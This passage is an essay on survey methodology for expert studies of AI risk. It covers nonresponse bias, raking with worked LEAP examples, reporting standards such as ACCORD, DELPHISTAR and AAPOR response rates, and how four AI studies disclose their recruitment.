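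However, when people with a certain trait are much more likely to respond, an opinion only partly related to that trait is overrepresented much less than the trait itself. Suppose that 80% of LEAP's invitees with EA ties hold some worried view, compared with 30% of the others. Then 37% of all invitees would hold the view, and 44% of respondents would. People with EA ties were 2.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees, but people who hold the view would be only about 1.3 times as likely to respond as those who don't.

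A similar calculation for the author survey gives an even smaller effect. Suppose the tenth of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about the effects of very advanced AI were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, and that 60% of them put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 38% of all respondents. Correcting for their higher response rate would lower the 38% only to about 36%, because the group is so small. This doesn't rule out selection among the other nine-tenths, some of whom may have had firm opinions without having thought much about the subject.

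On this evidence, a ratio between 1.3 and 2 seems plausible for a survey with a vague invitation, and it is more likely to skew the result towards worry than away from it. A ratio of 3 would require people to decide whether to take part directly on the basis of their views, which is easier to imagine when the invitation mentions catastrophe. Question wording matters about as much as moderate selection. Across four questions about extinction or similarly severe outcomes, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%.

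Some conclusions from the author survey would hold even under strong selection. With a ratio of three, 18% of authors would still put at least a 10% chance on such an outcome, which is a large enough minority to matter. Claims about majorities are easier to overturn. Grace and colleagues report that most respondents gave at least a 5% chance, but if the exact share were 55%, a ratio of 1.5 would reduce it to 45% of all invitees.

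Changes over time are also less sensitive to refusals than levels are, as the defender pointed out. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and by 2023 this had risen to 70%. If people with that view were twice as likely as others to respond in both years, the true figures would be about 32% and 54%, a similar rise. Refusals could explain the entire rise only if this relative likelihood of responding had become about 2.4 times as large between the two surveys.

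### How raking works

Organisers who know how respondents differ from invitees can give more weight to under-represented groups. With one trait, this takes a single step. For example, LEAP could halve the weight of respondents with EA ties and raise everyone else's by about a fifth. With several traits, correcting the balance of one usually changes the balance of another. Raking therefore adjusts for each trait in turn and repeats the cycle until all the totals match those of the invitees.

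The table shows 100 respondents, of whom 28 have EA ties and 8 work at a top AI lab, as in LEAP. The targets of 14% and 18% also come from LEAP. The overlap between the two traits is invented.

| | Unweighted | EA ties adjusted | Lab adjusted | EA ties adjusted again | Final | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA ties, top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| EA ties, elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
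| No EA ties, top lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| No EA ties, elsewhere | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 1.1 |
| Total with EA ties | 28 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 14.0 | 14.0 | |
| Total at top labs | 8 | 6.8 | 18.0 | 17.7 | 18.0 | |

The organisers first multiply the weights of everyone with EA ties by 14 ÷ 28 and everyone else's by 86 ÷ 72. This corrects the share with EA ties but lowers the lab total to 6.8, so they multiply the weights of lab staff by 18 ÷ 6.8 and everyone else's by 82 ÷ 93.2. The lab total is now right, but the share with EA ties has risen to 15.9%. Adjusting for EA ties again leaves the lab total only slightly off, and after another round or two neither figure changes noticeably.

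The organisers need only the total for each trait among invitees, not how the traits overlap. This helps with a small panel, where many combinations of age, continent and employer would contain nobody.

### What weighting did to LEAP's results

Murphy and colleagues raked LEAP's expert answers on years of experience, age, EA ties, gender, continent, education and employment at a top AI lab. They also gave the four expert communities equal weight, so the weighted panel does not quite match the initial list. Industry experts made up 36% of that list but count for 25% of the result.

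| | Initial list | Respondents, unweighted | Respondents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA ties | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

To see whether weighting changed the forecasts, Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted median for each question and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the unweighted forecasts. In each of the first three surveys, the typical effect on the experts' median was zero. The largest decrease was 0.38 standard deviations and the largest increase was 0.28. They conclude that weighting doesn't substantially change any of their results.

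That description fits most questions, though the results on a few shifted noticeably. If forecasts on a question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.38 standard deviations would be nearly eight points.

The standard deviation is also a poor measure of how much a forecast of a rare event has changed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly. Suppose a few very worried experts pushed the standard deviation on that question up to five percentage points. A rise in the median from 0.08% to 0.5% would then be less than a tenth of a standard deviation, even though the estimate would be about six times as large. The published check covers only the first three surveys, none of which dealt with catastrophe. Its result may not apply to catastrophe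 questions, because EA ties are likely to matter more for those than for questions such as the share of electricity that AI will use.

Horowitz and Manski show that weighted and unweighted results will be the same if the traits used for weighting are unrelated to the answers among respondents. The small changes from weighting in LEAP are therefore evidence that respondents with and without EA ties, or inside and outside the top labs, made similar forecasts on those questions, but not that the people who declined would have made similar forecasts too.

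### What raking cannot correct

Raking removes bias only if, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who declined. In the invented LEAP example, raking would lower the average risk from 9.2% to 7.1%. But suppose that in both groups the more worried people were more likely to answer. Those who declined might average 15% among people with EA ties and 3% among everyone else, instead of 20% and 5%. The invitees' true average would then be about 5%, and raking would have removed only half the error.

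Weighting may even move a result in the wrong direction. When Horowitz and Manski applied the official weights to the American employment survey, the employment rate rose from 78.0% to 79.6%. The higher rate is right only if about 87% of the people with missing answers had jobs. Yet other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to be employed than those who stayed. The official weights were designed for a larger sample that included extra groups, but researchers often used them for the smaller sample without those groups.

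Raking also can't correct for people missing from the initial list. LEAP's targets come from its initial frame, so if the frame has too few virologists, a perfectly weighted panel will have too few as well. Nonresponse can cause the same problem. If no lab staff without EA ties had answered, weighting could not have supplied their answers, and raking would have filled the lab quota with colleagues who have such ties.

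Raking can make a result depend on a handful of people. In the worked table, four lab employees without EA ties carry 13% of the total weight. If one of them changed a risk estimate from 5% to 80%, the panel's average would rise by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.75 without weighting. The unequal weights also make the average less precise, so that 100 respondents give about the same precision as 76 equally weighted ones. Organisers can cap the weights to limit these effects, but then the under-represented groups stay under-represented.

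## What should a study record about its invitations?

Anyone who wants to calculate a response rate, estimate coverage error or weight the answers needs to know whom the organisers tried to reach and what happened to each invitation. Only the organisers have this information, and they can't easily piece it together from old emails a year later. To judge a panel, a reader needs to know:

- how the organisers defined an expert
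- every source of names, and the date they searched it
- the rule for choosing people from each source
- how many people they invited from each source, and how many of those answered
- any later waves of invitations, and what prompted them
- whom they excluded, at what stage and why
- how many people joined through referrals
- what they offered for taking part.

A study should record how many people it invited from each source and how many of them answered, because the overall response rate doesn't show differences between sources. Suppose a study reports 400 invitations and 80 answers, a response rate of 20%. If 60 of the answers came from 100 invitees at AI safety organisations and 20 came from 300 machine learning professors, the two rates were 60% and 7%. Safety staff would then be a quarter of the invitees but three-quarters of the panel.

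### A recruitment record in detail

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public how AI would affect the American economy. It isn't about catastrophic risk, but its appendix describes recruitment in unusual detail.

The researchers wanted 50 people from each of three groups of economists: those who study AI, those who study growth and technology, and well-known economists. The general criteria were a doctorate in economics or a related field, a job as an economist at an organisation based in an OECD country (one of a group of mostly wealthy countries), and at least 300 citations for the first two groups or 1,000 for the third. A post at one of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions could replace the citation minimum. Economists in the AI group also needed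 at least one publication on the economics of AI. Papers that only used AI as a research tool did not qualify.

The organisers then named the pools from which they drew people. The table shows the main ones, with sizes before the removal of duplicates.

| Pool | Size | Whom they invited |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on the economics of AI | Top 300 by citations per year | The top ten, then two of every three |
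| Speakers and attendees at events on AI and the economy | 481 | A random half, then eligible people from the other half |
| Economists of AI at top-100 institutions | 636 | Everyone |
| Authors on growth and technology | Top 500 by citations per year | Everyone, after screening the lower half |
| Growth and technology economists at top-100 institutions | 2,203 | A random 1,000 |
| Staff of leading AI model developers | 454 | A quota from each company |
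| Staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,755 | A quota from each company |
| Researchers at 53 think tanks or think-tank programmes | 594 | Ten from each, then up to 15 |

In the second wave of think-tank invitations, the organisers invited more staff from any think tank where no more than 10% of invitees had responded, until they had approached 15 people or run out of contacts. The rule depended on how many people answered, not on what they said, so the organisers could not use it to steer the result.

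The organisers also admit that clerical errors in the second wave for model developers led them to invite too many people from some companies, in the worst case 65 instead of 50. An extra 15 people among 454 would hardly change the results, but readers can judge this only because the organisers published the numbers.

### Screening invitees with an AI agent

Checking thousands of people against these criteria by hand would take weeks. Karger and colleagues gave much of the work to an AI agent that searched the web for each person's public information and decided whether they qualified. They used a first version before sending invitations, and acknowledge that it relied on an older model and a poor setup. They spot-checked its results, but warn that it may not have picked out exactly the right people. After collecting the answers, they used an improved version, along with data gathered by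 people, to assign respondents to groups and decide whom to exclude.

An improved version of the screening agent could correct only one kind of error after the invitations go out. Suppose a pool contains 600 eligible people and 400 ineligible ones, and the first version wrongly rejects 60 of the eligible people and wrongly accepts 80 of the ineligible ones, so the organisers invite 620 people. They can later use the second version to remove any answers from the 80, but they have no answers from the 60, who were never invited. If the agent tends to reject people with little public information online, those 60 might include many government and company economists, and the study would have a coverage error that nobody could see in the answers.

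Organisers could measure this error by manually checking a random sample of the people the agent rejected. They could also record the agent's instructions, the model name, the date and the agent's reason for each decision. If screening happens after the answers arrive, whoever decides on exclusions shouldn't be able to see the forecasts.

### What the appendix leaves out

The appendix gives the number of invitations for most pools, but not the number of answers from each. Its demographic charts cover 27 industry professionals and 24 policy researchers, about half the target for each group. The two industry pools had 2,209 invitees before duplicates were removed, so a little over 1% of them appear in the charts. A reader can't tell whether the 27 mostly build leading AI models or work at other well-funded companies, and these two groups may know very different things.

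The appendix also omits how many people the AI agent rejected, how many invitations failed to arrive and what the organisers offered people for taking part. For superforecasters, it says only that the organisers used connections from earlier work.

Other gaps are smaller. The organisers say they drew events from five categories but describe only four. At institutions with more than 100 economists, they took the "first/random 100", which could mean a random draw or the top of an alphabetical list. They also don't make clear whether the second quota of 75 people at each well-funded company replaced the first quota of 50 or was added to it.

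The detail also lets a reader compare the definition of an expert with the people the organisers looked for. Economists at organisations anywhere in the OECD could qualify, but the events had to take place in the United States or online, and a ranking of well-known authors supplied only people at American institutions. This is reasonable for a study of the American economy, though the panel may represent European economists less well than the definition suggests.

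### What do reporting standards require?

Medical researchers have written several checklists for reporting studies that seek agreement among experts. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, list 35 items, several of which concern recruitment. Under these items, researchers should explain the criteria for including panelists, the reason for the panel's intended size and who made the selection. They should describe how they invited people, including where they advertised, how many invitations they sent and whether panelists could suggest others. They should also report incentives, departures from the plan, conflicts of interest, and the number of panelists and response rate at each step.

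CREDES, a 2017 standard for Delphi studies developed in palliative care, similarly calls for studies to report their selection criteria, details of recruitment, panelists' expertise, and response rates for each round. It also recommends a flow chart of the whole process.

Neither checklist includes a breakdown of invitations and answers by source, which readers need when organisers recruit through several routes. Gattrell and colleagues say that ACCORD is not intended for fields outside health, but AI researchers can still borrow its recruitment items because none of them is specific to medicine.

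A third standard, DELPHISTAR, covers the social sciences as well as health. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* describes how specialists in the Delphi method voted on what researchers should report. The final list includes the definition of an expert, the selection criteria, how the researchers found and recruited people, and how many they invited and how many took part in each round. It also includes how they dealt with missing perspectives, which would be useful to report for a panel on AI risk with few sceptics.

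An item on refusals and dropouts, including reminders and comparisons with people who didn't answer, failed by one vote. It needed support from 75% of the 56 people in the last round, or 42 votes, and got 41. Researchers can therefore meet the standard without discussing how refusals might have changed their panel.

*An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* says that no reporting guideline for Delphi studies is widely adopted yet, and that the newer ones are too recent to judge.

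### What counts as a response?

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, defines six response rates in its *Standards Definitions 10th edition* (2023). They differ in how they treat partly completed questionnaires and people who may not have been eligible. AAPOR's *Response Rates Overview* (2022) advises researchers to always publish both the rate and the formula they used.

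Two of the definitions suit a list on which everyone is known to be eligible:

Completes only = complete ÷ (complete + partial + refusals + people not reached + other)

With partials = (complete + partial) ÷ the same total

The results of an expert survey in five countries show how much these rates can differ. The organisers published the rate that includes partial responses, and the last column is calculated from their counts.

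| Country | Outcomes recorded | Complete | Partial | Rate with partials | Completes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 74 | 15 | 6 | 28.4% | 20.3% |
| Germany | 107 | 19 | 24 | 40.2% | 17.8% |
| Switzerland | 92 | 21 | 16 | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Turkey | 141 | 20 | 28 | 34.0% | 14.2% |
| United States | 208 | 21 | 28 | 23.6% | 10.1% |
| All | 622 | 96 | 102 | 31.8% | 15.4% |

Counting only complete interviews cuts the overall rate by more than half. It also changes the order of the countries, moving Australia from fourth place to second. The counts also reveal an inconsistency that a reader could not have noticed from the 31.8% alone. The organisers' list had 614 names, but they recorded 622 outcomes, and all eight extra outcomes are in the American row.

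Whether to count a partly completed survey depends on which questions the person skipped. AAPOR wants researchers to define complete and partial responses before collecting any, and one test it suggests is whether someone answered all the essential questions. In a survey on AI risk, a response missing only the question about extinction might count as complete for a paper on AI progress but not for one on catastrophe.

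The response rate can also depend on how many of the people invited were eligible. Suppose a study invites 1,000 people but requires two years of work on AI risk. Of the 200 who reply, 150 qualify and finish, and 50 do not qualify. The other 800 never reply, so their eligibility is unknown. If all of them were eligible, the response rate is 150 out of 950, or 16%. If only 75% were, the same share as among those who replied, it is 150 out of 750, or 20%.

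Author surveys avoid this problem because everyone on the list has published at the right venue. But by AAPOR's reasoning, an author whose email bounced still counts as an eligible nonrespondent. Including these authors would lower the 2023 survey's response rate from 15% to about 14%.

Studies with several rounds should report a cumulative response rate as well as a rate for each round. In the DELPHISTAR study, 81% of the people who completed the second round also completed the third, but the final panel was 6% of the specialists reached by email. The organisers identified 1,072 specialists and reached 934, of whom 91 completed the first round and 56 the last.

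AAPOR advises against the term "response rate" for online panels of volunteers, because a high rate among people who chose to join doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of bias. It prefers "participation rate", the number of usable answers divided by the number of personal invitations. The same caution makes sense for expert panels that organisers pick by judgment or referral.

AAPOR also recommends a full account of what happened to every invitation. For a panel on AI risk, this could be a table with a row for each source and columns for the number of people who were found, were excluded, were invited, could not be reached, refused, did not reply, partly finished and finished. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they preferred.

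### What do the main AI studies disclose?

The table compares the descriptions of recruitment in four studies. The first two are the 2023 author survey and LEAP.

| Item | Grace and colleagues | Murphy and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues | Karger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an expert | Author at one of six venues in 2022 | Prominent member of one of four communities | Two years in a relevant role, or three research contributions | Separate criteria for each group |
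| Sources of names | Six named venues | Named databases, companies and think tanks | Four channels, described in general terms | Named databases, rankings and events, some with dates |
| Selection rule | Everyone with an email address | Rankings, quotas and random draws | Screening questions | Rankings, quotas, random draws and an AI agent |
| Invited, by source | One total | Size of each community's list | One total for two channels, none for the others | Most pools, before removing duplicates |
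| Answered, by source | Older and newer venues, for people who opened the survey | Each community | Tracked channels together | Not in the appendix |
| Later waves | An early pilot | Additions to each list | None described | Described for four pools |
| Exclusions | Failed addresses | Seven referred people | Criteria, without the number rejected | Criteria, without the number rejected |
| Referrals | Not used | 172 people invited, number taking part unclear | Not separated from direct invitations | None described |
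| Payment | $50 | $2,000 a year | None described | Not in the appendix |

Murphy and colleagues come closest to a full record, because a reader can compare the people listed in each community with those who took part. Grace and colleagues needed to disclose less, since they built their whole list with one rule. Karger and colleagues explain thoroughly how they chose invitees but say much less about who answered.

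Saeri and colleagues give the least information about where people came from, partly because they did not track two of their channels. But they publish their data, include a participant flow chart in a supplement, and disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Readers need to know who funded a study because distrust of a sponsor can keep people from taking part.

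### How much can organisers reveal about panelists?

Publishing the names of everyone invited would let outsiders check whether any groups were left out, but people who declined never agreed to appear in the study, and their employers might object to seeing them linked to a survey about catastrophe. If organisers invite people from a fixed list of authors, they can instead publish the rule used to compile it. Anyone can then work out who was on the list, but not who answered.

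Naming panelists is easier to justify if they consent. The specialists who voted on DELPHISTAR disagreed about naming panelists. Some argued that readers understand a judgment better when they know who made it, while others doubted that the most relevant people would still take part if they were named. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends naming experts who agree to it and suggests listing their qualifications in an attachment, which can also disclose conflicts of interest.

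Saeri and colleagues credit 183 people outside the core team as authors and thank another 54 by name, along with others who chose to remain anonymous. If all 183 were on the panel, about 35 of the 272 panelists stayed anonymous. The organisers kept individual answers separate from names, so readers know who most of the panelists were but not what each one said.

Authorship rewards people for months of work, but it may appeal more to academics than to government or company staff, who gain less from another publication. It may also put off people who disagree with the results. Saeri and colleagues conclude that urgent action is needed, and a panelist who gave every risk a low probability might not want to put their name to that conclusion. Organisers could offer acknowledgment without authorship, or let panelists publish a dissent.

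Organisers who publish only counts protect people better, but small groups can still reveal information about individuals. Gattrell and colleagues, for example, report that one of their 58 first-round panelists lived in Oceania. That is harmless on its own, but if a study of AI risk also published each region's average probability of extinction, the average for a region with one panelist would be that person's answer. Combining small groups prevents this but loses some detail.

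The organisers could also lodge the full invitation list with a third party, such as a university archive or an ethics office. An auditor could then check the published counts against the list and confirm that the organisers followed their own rule, without revealing any names. This would take time and money, and readers would have to trust the auditor. It would be most useful for hand-picked panels, because outsiders can't rebuild their invitation lists.

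### Registering the recruitment plan in advance

Even a complete record doesn't show whether the organisers chose their rules before or after seeing the answers. Suppose the first 50 panelists give an average risk of 8%. The organisers then decide that the panel lacks safety specialists and recruit 25, who average 20%, raising the overall average to 12%. The addition may have been sensible, but organisers who hoped for a higher figure could have done the same thing. Organisers could also stop recruiting when they liked the average, or tighten the definition of an expert to exclude people whose answers they disliked.

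Registering a plan means putting a dated copy in a public archive before recruitment begins. Journals don't require this, but *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* recommends it as best practice because readers can then see what changed and consider how the changes affected the findings. In the example, they would see that the 25 specialists were added late, and could ask for the two averages separately.

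*Expert identification & selection protocol*, the plan for the Delphi study on theory in psychology, shows how specific organisers can be. It has a version number and gives the exact search terms for three databases. The organisers will look at the first 50 results, and at 50 more if they don't find enough experts. They will then invite people in alphabetical order until they fill about ten places, with at least a third of invitations going to people who aren't men.

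Inviting candidates in alphabetical order stops organisers from favouring their friends, but it gives people at one end of the alphabet a better chance of being invited. Because surnames vary by country, this bias could change the panel's mix of nationalities. A random order would avoid this, and organisers could let others check it by publishing the code and random seed.

A registered plan can be flexible. Organisers rarely know how many people will accept, so they can register a rule for a second wave, such as inviting the next 200 people on the list if fewer than 50 have answered after four weeks. They can also say in advance how they will handle unexpected problems and who, without seeing the answers, will decide on exclusions.

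The date of registration matters as much as the content. Gattrell and colleagues registered their project on 20 January 2022, but a newsletter had already carried an invitation to potential panelists in October 2021. They didn't settle the mix of panelists they wanted until June 2022, four months before the first round of voting. A plan registered after recruitment has begun can't show that early replies didn't influence whom the organisers approached next. None of this suggests that Gattrell and colleagues manipulated the panel, and readers know about the timing only because they published the dates.
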